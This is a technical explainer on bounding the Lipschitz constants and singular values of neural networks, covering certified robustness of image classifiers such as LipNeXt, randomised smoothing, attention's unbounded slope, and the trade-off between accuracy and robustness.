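Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which slide a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. L depends on the singular values of the map from the whole image to the whole output, which can differ from those of the kernel written as a matrix.

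A three-by-three kernel with nine weights of 1/3 has length 1 as a vector, which meets the limit, but the layer triples an image of uniform brightness because each output adds up nine pixels multiplied by 1/3. This is possible because each pixel contributes to nine outputs. Multiplying the kernel matrix's spectral norm by 3 gives a valid upper bound on the layer's spectral norm for any three-by-three kernel, but the bound is often too high. For example, a kernel whose only nonzero weight is 1 shifts the image, so the layer's spectral norm is 1, while the bound is 3.

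Computing the exact singular values takes more work. For a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels (numbers per pixel), the full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64, one per spatial frequency, whose singular values together are those of the layer. However, the work grows with the cube of the number of channels. With 512 channels, the small matrices contain about 114 times as many numbers as the kernel.

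In *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022) reduce the work of finding the singular values by splitting each convolution into three. The first and last only mix the channels at each pixel, using matrices with perpendicular, unit-length columns or rows. The middle one is an ordinary convolution with fewer channels. They prove that the non-zero singular values of the whole layer are those of the middle convolution. Reducing 512 channels to 128 cuts the number of matrix entries per frequency to a sixteenth, and the work of finding the singular values to about a 64th. However, the layer can no longer represent every convolution.

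The Cayley map also works on convolutions when applied at each frequency. But the resulting kernel is as large as the image, so every such layer has to transform its data to frequencies and back, even after training. For manifold optimisation, Brau and colleagues know of no update that changes a convolution kernel directly while keeping the limit on the singular values.

### Training for larger margins

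A built-in limit does not make a classifier robust by itself, so training also has to enlarge the margins. A network that gives every class the same score has L = 0 but cannot tell the classes apart. With L = 1, by the formula r = m/(√2 L), a certified radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41.

One common loss function subtracts an offset from the correct class's logit and divides all the logits by a temperature t before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is then low only if the correct class's original logit exceeds every other logit by more than the offset. For a target radius r, the usual offset is √2 L r.

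Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a margin of 0.3, and t is 0.1. Without an offset, the scaled margin is 0.3/0.1 = 3, and the loss is so low that training pushes the margin up only weakly. An offset of 0.2 reduces the scaled margin to (0.3 − 0.2)/0.1 = 1, which makes the push 5.7 times as strong.

The temperature also affects how tight the limit is during training. Chiron and colleagues treat it as part of L, since rescaling the logits rescales L. A network with L = 1 and t = 0.1 is equivalent to one with L = 10 under the cross-entropy loss. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on clean images.

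### How LipNeXt works

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, combine manifold optimisation with a design that contains no convolutions. It also avoids attention layers, whose Lipschitz constants are hard to control. A LipNeXt block works as follows:

1. It adds a trained number to each position in the image, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
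3. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. The other three quarters stay in place.
4. It multiplies by the transpose of R and then by a second orthogonal matrix, M, and adds a constant to each channel.
5. It replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

The shifts let neighbouring positions exchange information, as a convolution would. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%.

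Every step in the block preserves length to first order. The shifts only reorder values, and the absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The block's Jacobian is therefore orthogonal almost everywhere, so the product bound stays tight across blocks. After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel across all positions, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

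The optimiser saves time by truncating the series for the exponential map. For the smallest updates, it keeps only I + A + A²/2, where A is the update. For the largest update that uses this formula, the error can raise a singular value by about 0.00002%. Over 5,000 such steps, the excess could grow to about 0.1%. After each pass through the training data, the optimiser therefore computes the singular value decomposition of each matrix and resets all singular values to 1. Without this reset, certified accuracy at the smallest radius on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

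### LipNeXt on CIFAR-10

The table shows certified robust accuracy in per cent at three radii. BRONet is an earlier network with L = 1 that computes its convolutions through Fourier transforms. The networks in the last three rows were also trained on images from an image generator.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
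| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At about the same size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points higher than BRONet's at the three radii. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt beat BRONet by 3.4, 1.2 and 1.3 points, but it had more than seven times as many parameters. Adding generated images made a bigger difference, raising BRONet's certified accuracy at the largest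 radius by 12 points.

These radii are small. Spreading a perturbation of length 36/255 equally over all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by about 0.65 brightness levels on a scale of 255. At 108/255, the change is about two levels.

The largest LipNeXt's clean accuracy is less than a point below the 93.5% that Roth and colleagues' seven-layer network reached with ordinary training. That network was much smaller and did not use generated images, so the comparison does not show how much limiting the singular values reduces accuracy.

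### LipNeXt on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius on ImageNet. LiResNet, an earlier design, estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and adds the product of these estimates to the loss.

| Model | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
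| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt improved on LiResNet by 8.2 points, with about 40 times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, it was 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained without generated images, but 0.5 points ahead of BRONet trained with them. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so adding them might improve it further.

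*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024) cites proofs that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, which is a reason to expect larger networks to do better. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing its depth from 32 to 128 layers helped less, raising accuracy from 26.2% to 26.8%. Training remained practical even with a billion parameters. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

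LipNeXt trains quickly partly because it uses bfloat16, a number format that can round each number by up to about 0.4%. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can invalidate certificates. Murray found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier, because its proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. He also shows that someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. His method adds a separate bound on the rounding error.

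### Ordinary training and randomised smoothing

On ImageNet, limiting L still comes with a large loss of clean accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% for BEiT-large, which has no built-in limit, while the best LipNeXt reaches 57.0%. BEiT-large also benefits from pretraining, so the limit probably does not explain the whole gap.

Randomised smoothing can certify a model like BEiT-large without changing its layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing also creates a Lipschitz limit. If p is the probability that a noisy copy is assigned to a given class, and s is the standard deviation of the noise, then the inverse of the normal distribution function, applied to p, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s for any base model. With s = 0.5 and probabilities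 of 90% and 10% for the top two classes, the certified radius is 0.64.

The software has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically less than 0.1% according to Hu and colleagues. They also say that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations per image, whereas LipNeXt needs one.

Hu and colleagues chose radius 1 because work on smoothing often uses it, but they compare the two approaches only in words and give no accuracies for smoothing. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* aimed to narrow the gap between Lipschitz methods and smoothing, which suggests that smoothing was ahead in 2024. Some of the best smoothing results are on other datasets. For example, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.25 on MNIST, where Hu and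 colleagues did not test LipNeXt.

Any comparison on ImageNet would also have to account for small samples. Because smoothing is slow, researchers usually test it on about 1% of the validation images, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* used only 250. At a certified accuracy of 50%, a random sample of that size has a standard error of about three points, so a lead of a few points could easily be due to chance.

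## Applying the measure to transformers and language models

LipNeXt leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that lets one word or image patch influence how the model processes another. Language models depend on attention, but its standard form has no global Lipschitz constant, so capping the singular values of the weight matrices is not enough to limit L. An engineer also has to limit the size of the inputs or change the attention formula.

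### Why standard attention has no global limit

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. An attention layer replaces each vector x_i with a weighted average over all n tokens:

output_i = Σ_j P_ij V x_j

The weights P_i1, …, P_in are the softmax of the scores (Qx_i)·(Kx_j)/√k. Q, K and V are trained matrices, and k is the number of entries in Qx_i. The weights depend on the tokens and change faster when the tokens are large. If the weights were constant, the layer would be linear and have the same Jacobian at every input.

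*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that self-attention's slope has no upper limit. The argument works even when each token is a single number. Take the tokens 0, 10 and −10, and set Q, K, V and k to 1. The first token's scores are all 0, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. Moving the first token to 0.01 changes its scores to about 0, 0.1 and −0.1. This shifts weight from −10 to 10 and moves the output to 0.67, which is 67 times as far as the token moved.

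At this point, the slope equals the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3. For tokens 0, 100 and −100, the slope is 6,667. Kim and colleagues show that adding constants to Qx_i and Kx_j does not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues note that attention layers with several heads (sets of Q, K and V working in parallel) have the same problem.

The slope is this steep only in a narrow range of inputs. If the first token is 1 instead of 0, almost all its attention weight goes to the token 10, and the slope of its output with respect to its own value falls from 67 to about 0.009. A limit on the slope that holds for every input must still be at least as large as the steepest slope.

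Kim and colleagues propose a different score, based on the negative squared distance between Qx_i and Kx_j, with Q and K equal. With this score, the distant tokens at 10 and −10 in the example get almost no weight, and the slope is about 1. Kim and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is finite for any fixed number of tokens n, although their bound for Euclidean distances grows slightly faster than √n.

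### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Standard attention has a finite L if no token's vector is longer than some fixed R. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice because the input space is finite. Most transformers also normalise each vector before attention, which keeps its length below a value that depends only on the trained parameters.

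Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for one attention head

L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where A = KᵀQ/√k and the bars denote the spectral norm. For long texts, this bound grows in proportion to √n. A second bound, ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²), does not depend on n but grows extremely fast with R. The table compares them for ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1.

| R | First bound, n = 100 | First bound, n = 400 | Second bound, any n |
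|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 77 | 30 |
| 2 | 140 | 279 | about 38,800 |

Castin and colleagues calculate that for real text in trained BERT and GPT-2 models, the second bound would become useful only at lengths no text reaches. Dividing the layer's output by this bound would guarantee L ≤ 1 at every length, but they warn that the layer would then have very little expressive power on short texts.

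The factor √n appears because many outputs can copy the same token. In the example with tokens 1, 10 and −10, the first two outputs are both almost exactly 10. Moving the second token by 0.1 moves both outputs by 0.1, so the combined change is 0.1√2. If all n outputs copied one token, the factor would be √n. A requirement for an attention layer should therefore state the sequence length and whether it applies to the combined change in all outputs or only to the change in the most affected one.

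Language models usually apply a mask that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Castin and colleagues prove a similar bound for this case, with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1.

### How the singular values grow on real text

Castin and colleagues also measured the largest singular value of individual attention layers. They fed the models passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. Each token is represented by 768 numbers, so a layer's Jacobian for 100 tokens has 5.9 billion entries. They therefore used power iteration, which avoids building the full matrix.

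In BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, the largest singular value grew roughly as the fourth root of the text length n. Making a text 16 times as long therefore roughly doubled the value, whereas the worst-case rate of √n would have quadrupled it. Inputs designed to be difficult did reach the √n rate, but for the untrained GPT-2 this required vectors with a norm of 100, compared with about 28 for real text.

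In the trained GPT-2, however, the largest singular value could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger vectors after normalisation. The bound assumes a fixed R, so this growth does not contradict it. It does mean that an engineer cannot use √n to extrapolate from measurements of a language model on short prompts.

### A bound that uses the attention weights

The bounds above depend on the sizes of the tokens and the weight matrices, but not on how a layer distributes its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, take this into account. For one head, they prove that the largest singular value of the Jacobian is at most

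‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ max_i ‖M(P_i)‖)

X is the matrix of all the token vectors, P is the matrix of attention weights, and M(P_i) is the Jacobian of the softmax for token i. The first term covers the effect of changing the vectors being averaged, and the second covers the effect of changing the attention weights.

For attention weights p, the softmax Jacobian has p_i(1 − p_i) on its diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. Its largest singular value reaches its maximum of 0.5 when a token's attention is split equally between two tokens. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the value is about 0.02, so a small change in the scores hardly changes the weights. Spreading the attention equally over 100 tokens gives 0.01. The weights are therefore least sensitive to the scores when attention is either concentrated on one token or spread over many.

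Computing this singular value for every token would be slow, so Yudin and colleagues use an upper bound, p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ is the largest weight and p₂ the second largest. For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bound is 0.42 and the exact value is 0.41. In ViT-L, a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens, the bound's average error was 3.5%, compared with 85% for an earlier bound.

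For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, Yudin and colleagues' bound on the whole attention layer is 134, twice the true value of 67, while Castin and colleagues' first bound is 625. Yudin and colleagues' bound was also tighter on average in ViT-L, across 5,000 photographs of 196 tokens each, though in the worst case it can grow faster with the number of tokens.

### Penalising the softmax Jacobian

Yudin and colleagues turn the bound into a training penalty called JaSMin. For each head in each layer, it adds to the loss the logarithm of the largest value of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) across tokens. This pushes attention towards either one token or an even spread. A second version penalises the ratio between this value and the corresponding one for the k-th largest weight, which favours an even spread over at least k tokens.

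The table compares JaSMin with Specformer on ViT-B, a smaller image transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Specformer penalises the largest singular values of Q, K and V. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255 or 4/255. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.1% | 27.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
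| Specformer, all three matrices | 90.1% | 28.1% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.8% | 32.6% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| JaSMin, ratio with k = 10 | 91.1% | 30.3% | 15.5% | 2.5% |

The ratio version improved accuracy under PGD by two to three points without lowering clean accuracy. But AutoAttack still made every network misclassify nearly all images. The PGD attack used only four steps, so its results probably overstate the robustness of all four networks.

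JaSMin also considerably reduced the largest singular value of the whole network's Jacobian on the CIFAR-100 test images, whereas Specformer hardly changed the average value. Yudin and colleagues left out the first layer, which turns pixels into tokens, so the measurement excludes any amplification there. A stronger penalty was not always better. On CIFAR-10, the ratio version with k = 30 and a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy under the weaker PGD attack from 45.5% to 36.7%.

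All these experiments used images. The ratio version does not work directly with the masks in language models, because the first k − 1 tokens have fewer than k tokens to attend to, which makes the penalty unbounded. The first version avoids this problem, but Yudin and colleagues did not test it on text.

### Training transformers with an enforced limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, guarantee a limit for the whole network. Besides capping each weight matrix with the methods described earlier, they changed the architecture:

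- A residual unit computes a weighted average of its input and the block's output, with weights (N − 1)/N and 1/N for N units, instead of adding the two. If the block has L = 1, so does the unit.
- Attention divides its scores by the length of the query vector instead of by the square root of that length, and divides its output by 3. This gives L = 1 if the vectors have a root-mean-square (RMS) size of at most 1.
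- The network has no normalisation layers. These divide by the spread of a vector's entries, which can greatly amplify changes when the spread is small.

The size of a change is the largest RMS change in any token's vector, so the factor √n does not appear. The proof of a bound starts by calculating how large the vectors could become at each layer. These sizes give a bound for each attention block, and the blocks' bounds are then combined.

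The method worked well on a small transformer, with about two million parameters, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare. With L below 2, it had a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary transformer, although Newhouse and colleagues say the ordinary one may not have been carefully tuned. Raising the limit on L to about 6 reduced the loss to 1.20.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. LipsFormer, an earlier design, does not cap the weights during training. Activations are the intermediate numbers in the network.

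| Model | Cap on weights | Proved L | Next-token accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.13 | 61 |
| Enforced limit | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| Enforced limit | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| Enforced limit | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

With a bound of L = 10, the model gave the correct next token, on geometric average, about a sixth of the probability that the ordinary transformer did. Matching the ordinary transformer required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The software let the weights exceed their cap by about 10%, so the bound of 10 may be slightly too low if it was calculated from the nominal cap.

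The bound grows so quickly because it multiplies across layers. In a network with 24 residual units, if each block had a bound of 100, each unit would have a bound of 23/24 + 100/24, or about 5.1, and the network's bound would be about 10¹⁷. Looser caps also allow larger vectors, which raise the bound on each attention block.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee, but it does not show that the model is sensitive. Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as evidence that the model operates far from the worst case. But the size of the activations does not indicate how fast they change with the input. The team did not measure the transformers' singular values, so the gap between the bound and the actual sensitivity is unknown. They tested adversarial attacks on simple image classifiers, not transformers. Of two classifiers with 45% clean accuracy, the one with a bound of 15 kept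 more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619.

### What a small change to a text means

Because tokens cannot change by small amounts, researchers compute a language model's Jacobian with respect to the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for its tokens. Most small changes to an embedding produce a vector that matches no token.

If the nearest other embedding is 0.8 away from a word's own, a certified radius of 0.2 around that word covers no edits. Replacing the word moves the input by at least 0.8, and the linear approximation may be poor over that distance. Replacing four words, each with one 0.8 away, moves the input by a Euclidean distance of 1.6. Inserting or deleting a word changes the number of inputs, so the original text's embeddings can't be subtracted from the edited text's to give a vector to multiply by the Jacobian.

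A Lipschitz bound covers replacements, but it may be too weak to certify any. Suppose the model with L = 10 has one embedding replaced by a perpendicular one, both with an RMS size of 1. The embedding changes by an RMS size of 1.41, so the logits could change by an RMS size of up to 14.1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is a Euclidean length of about 3,200. Guaranteeing the same next token would require a margin of about 4,500, far above what language models normally produce.

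As with pixel values, a developer could lower the singular values by rescaling the embeddings, without changing the model's response to any text. A requirement could prevent this by stating distances relative to the typical distance between embeddings. These distances would still not reliably reflect how much an edit changes the meaning, since words with opposite meanings may have similar embeddings.

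A more direct way to specify a language model's robustness is to say which edits to a text must leave the answer unchanged. A text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about five million possible one-token replacements. Multiplying the Jacobian by the difference between the new and old tokens' embeddings gives a first-order estimate of a replacement's effect, which can help in choosing which replacements to test. Small changes to the embeddings are a realistic threat only if an attacker can supply vectors directly. Small changes to an image's pixels remain possible even when the model is a transformer.

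### Why the detached Jacobian does not measure sensitivity

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses another matrix, the detached Jacobian. Computing it involves treating some intermediate values as constants during differentiation. For a given text, multiplying this matrix by the input embeddings reproduces the model's output vector almost exactly. In tests on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the error was about a millionth of the output's standard deviation. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

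The function x² illustrates the difference between the detached and ordinary slopes. At x = 3, writing the function as x times x and freezing the first factor gives a detached slope of 3. Multiplying that slope by the input gives the correct output, 9, while the ordinary slope of 6 gives 18. But if x rises to 3.1, the output rises by 0.61. The ordinary slope predicts a rise of 0.6, while the detached slope predicts only 0.3.

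Freezing the attention weights removes the effect that makes attention's slope unbounded. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the slope would be 1/3 instead of 67. Freezing can also make a model look more sensitive than it is. For positive x, the function x/|x| is always 1, so its slope is zero, but freezing |x| at 0.1 gives a slope of 10. The singular values of a detached Jacobian describe how the output for one text is built from its embeddings, but as these examples show, they are neither an upper nor a lower bound on sensitivity.

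### Measurements on recent models

Castin and colleagues measured BERT and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019. Yudin and colleagues applied their bound to the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a 2025 model that handles both images and text. Their bound was again lower than the earlier bounds, on 100 images of about 1,500 tokens each. They did not compute the true values because this would have taken too much computation. The image-processing part has 24 layers with 16 heads each, which makes 38,400 Jacobians for the 100 images.

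None of these measurements gives the largest singular value of a complete language model's Jacobian. Power iteration could estimate it, but outsiders cannot run the required backward passes on a model whose weights are private.

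## Choosing how strict to be: accuracy and useful sensitivity

A model that gives the same output for every input has singular values of zero everywhere, so it meets any upper limit on them but is useless. A model has to respond to the differences it is supposed to detect, so there is a lowest workable limit, which depends on the data.

### The lowest limit the data allow

Suppose two inputs are 0.4 apart, and the model must output +1 for one and −1 for the other. Its output has to change by 2 over a distance of 0.4, so L must be at least 2/0.4 = 5, however many parameters the model has.

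An L of 5 is also enough. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) construct a suitable function for any dataset in which examples with opposite labels are more than c apart. The function equals 1 at each positive example and falls with slope 2/c in every direction, reaching 0 at a distance of c/2. Around each negative example it rises from −1 to 0 in the same way, and everywhere else it is 0. It has L = 2/c and the correct sign at every point less than c/2 from an example. For the pair above, the slope 2/c is 5 and the safe radius c/2 is 0.2.

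For a classifier, the floor applies to the ratio of L to the margin, because rescaling the logits changes L. Suppose two inputs a distance d apart belong to different classes, and the classifier gives each correct class a margin of at least m. The difference between the two classes' logits then changes by at least 2m from one input to the other. It can change by at most √2 L d, so L/m is at least √2/d. With d = 0.4 this is 3.54, the same as the cap that the earlier requirement set for a certified radius of 0.2. No classifier could have a certified radius of 0.25 at both of these inputs.

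### Estimating the floor

For a model that predicts a number, an engineer can take every pair of examples and divide the difference between their target outputs by the distance between their inputs. The largest quotient is the floor for the sensitivity limit, because a lower limit would prevent the model from fitting every example exactly. For a classifier, the engineer only needs to find each example's nearest neighbour from another class.

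Huster and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from each image to the nearest image of another class in MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 95% of the images, this distance was at least 4.06 on MNIST and 4.58 on CIFAR-10. The data would therefore allow those images safe radii of half these distances, or about 2.0 and 2.3. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt was 108/255, or 0.42, so the distance between classes did not limit those networks.

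The maximum over all pairs is sensitive to bad data. If the same image appears twice with different labels, the floor is infinite. The engineer can use a percentile instead, as Huster and colleagues did, or allow some error in the outputs. If each output in the first example may miss its target by 0.2, the outputs need to differ by only 1.6, and the floor drops from 5 to 4. Adding examples can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a floor estimated from a sample may be too low for the inputs the model will receive in use.

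### Choosing the penalty coefficient

A penalty on the Jacobian can reduce a model's sensitivity below the minimum needed to fit the data. For example, the model f(x) = wx needs a slope of 5 to fit targets of +1 at x = 0.2 and −1 at x = −0.2. If the loss is the mean squared error plus (λ/2)w², the best slope is w = 0.4/(0.08 + λ), which is less than 5 for any λ > 0.

| λ | Slope w | Output at x = 0.2 |
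|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.32 | 1 | 0.2 |

Every positive λ takes the slope below the floor of 5. If the output is a prediction of some quantity, the penalty has made it wrong. If only the sign matters, the penalty has done no harm, but it has done no good either, because the decision boundary is still at zero. In a deeper network the penalty can also move the boundary, and the engineer has to find out by experiment whether it moves the right way:

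1. Train models with several coefficients, for example zero and then a series in which each is three times the last.
2. On validation data, measure each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack (or certified accuracy) at the radius the requirement names.
3. Plot one accuracy against the other and discard any model that another model beats on both.
4. Of the models that meet the minimum clean accuracy, pick the one with the highest robust accuracy, and measure it again on fresh test data.

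In Hoffman and colleagues' sweep, robustness rose and clean accuracy fell as λ grew, which is the usual pattern, but a stronger penalty doesn't always add robustness. Huster and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST with a penalty on the product of the layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty at first increased the perturbation size they could certify, but beyond some point it only reduced clean accuracy.

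Networks with a built-in limit have a similar curve, which the loss function controls. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) traced it on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks (L = 1, 0.4 million parameters) by varying either the margin in the loss or a factor τ that multiplies the logits (the inverse of the temperature t described earlier). With well-chosen settings, such a network reached 88.2% accuracy on validation images.

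They also show why the average certified radius is a bad criterion for choosing a model, even if wrong answers count as negative radii. The classifier that maximises this average can be barely more accurate than guessing, even when the two classes do not overlap. Certified accuracy at a stated radius avoids this problem because a few very large radii cannot make up for many wrong answers.

### Can a limited network draw any decision boundary?

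Researchers disagree about whether limiting L has to reduce accuracy. They usually guarantee the limit by keeping the product of the layers' norms small. Huster and colleagues argue that this restricts what a ReLU network can represent. Their example is |x|, whose L is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of the layers' norms is then 2.

They prove that no other arrangement of the layers does better against attacks that may change every input by up to a fixed amount. The proof follows the function along a line and adds the sizes of all its changes of slope to the absolute slopes at the two ends. In a network whose layers' norms multiply to k, this total cannot exceed 2k. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k is at least 2. For a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten kinks, the total is 22, so k is at least 11, although L is still 1.

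Huster and colleagues extend the result to Euclidean distances using an inequality that does not always hold. It fails for a column of two ones, which has a spectral norm of √2 but a norm of 1 in their measure. Brau and colleagues cite a related proof by Anil and co-authors that ReLU networks with limited norms cannot represent |x| while preserving the gradient's length.

Béthune and colleagues call Huster and colleagues' conclusion a misconception about networks with L = 1. Dividing any classifier's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives L = 1 without changing its predictions. They also prove that for any two-class decision rule whose classes are closed sets, there is a function with L = 1 that has the right sign everywhere and a slope of 1 almost everywhere. As a demonstration, they trained a network with L = 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only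 memorise.

One explanation for the poor accuracy of earlier networks is their loss function. With L = 1, the outputs cannot grow large enough to bring the cross-entropy loss near zero. With τ = 1, a correct output of 0.3 has a loss of 0.55, close to the 0.69 for a pure guess. With τ = 10, the loss is 0.05. In a two-dimensional example, the network ignored a small cluster containing a tenth of each class when τ was low, but fit it when τ was high.

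The two results are compatible. The rescaling argument proves that the limit doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that an accurate network can have large certified radii. A ReLU network whose norms multiply to 1 can represent |x|/2, which has the same shape as |x| but gives certificates half as large. For the ten-kink zigzag, the certificates shrink by a factor of at least 11. Huster and colleagues have therefore found a loss of provable robustness, which Béthune and colleagues have shown need not reduce accuracy. Béthune and colleagues exclude regression, where the outputs have a fixed scale and the floor applies to L itself.

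Better layers avoid much of the accuracy loss. With the MinMax activation, a network can compute |x| by turning x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, sorting the pair, subtracting the smaller number from the larger, and dividing the result by √2. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the bound is exact.

Brau and colleagues report that networks with sorting activations can approximate any function with L = 1, although the proof does not carry over directly to Euclidean distances. Residual ReLU networks with L = 1 can do the same on a bounded, closed set of inputs. Both results cover only functions with a single output. Most classifiers have several outputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no proof for that case.

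### How far apart the classes are

If images of different classes were nearly identical, accuracy and robustness would conflict for any network. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are in four datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

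| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

If two images have different labels, a classifier can be robust at both only up to half the distance between them. Half the smallest such distance is 0.106 for CIFAR-10, more than three times the usual attack size, and 0.047 for SVHN, one and a half times that size. Yang and colleagues calculated these figures after removing a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

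"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. The classifier computes the distance from the input to the nearest image of each class, divides it by r, and picks the class with the smallest result. For an image in class y, the result for y is 0 and every other result is at least 2. A perturbation of size r changes each result by at most 1, so no other result can fall below the one for y.

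The theorem assumes every possible image keeps this distance, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. It also assumes the classifier has access to every possible member of each class. Huster and colleagues warn that their similar construction would probably do badly on new images. So these results show that accuracy and robustness are compatible on such data, but they don't show that training can find a classifier with both.

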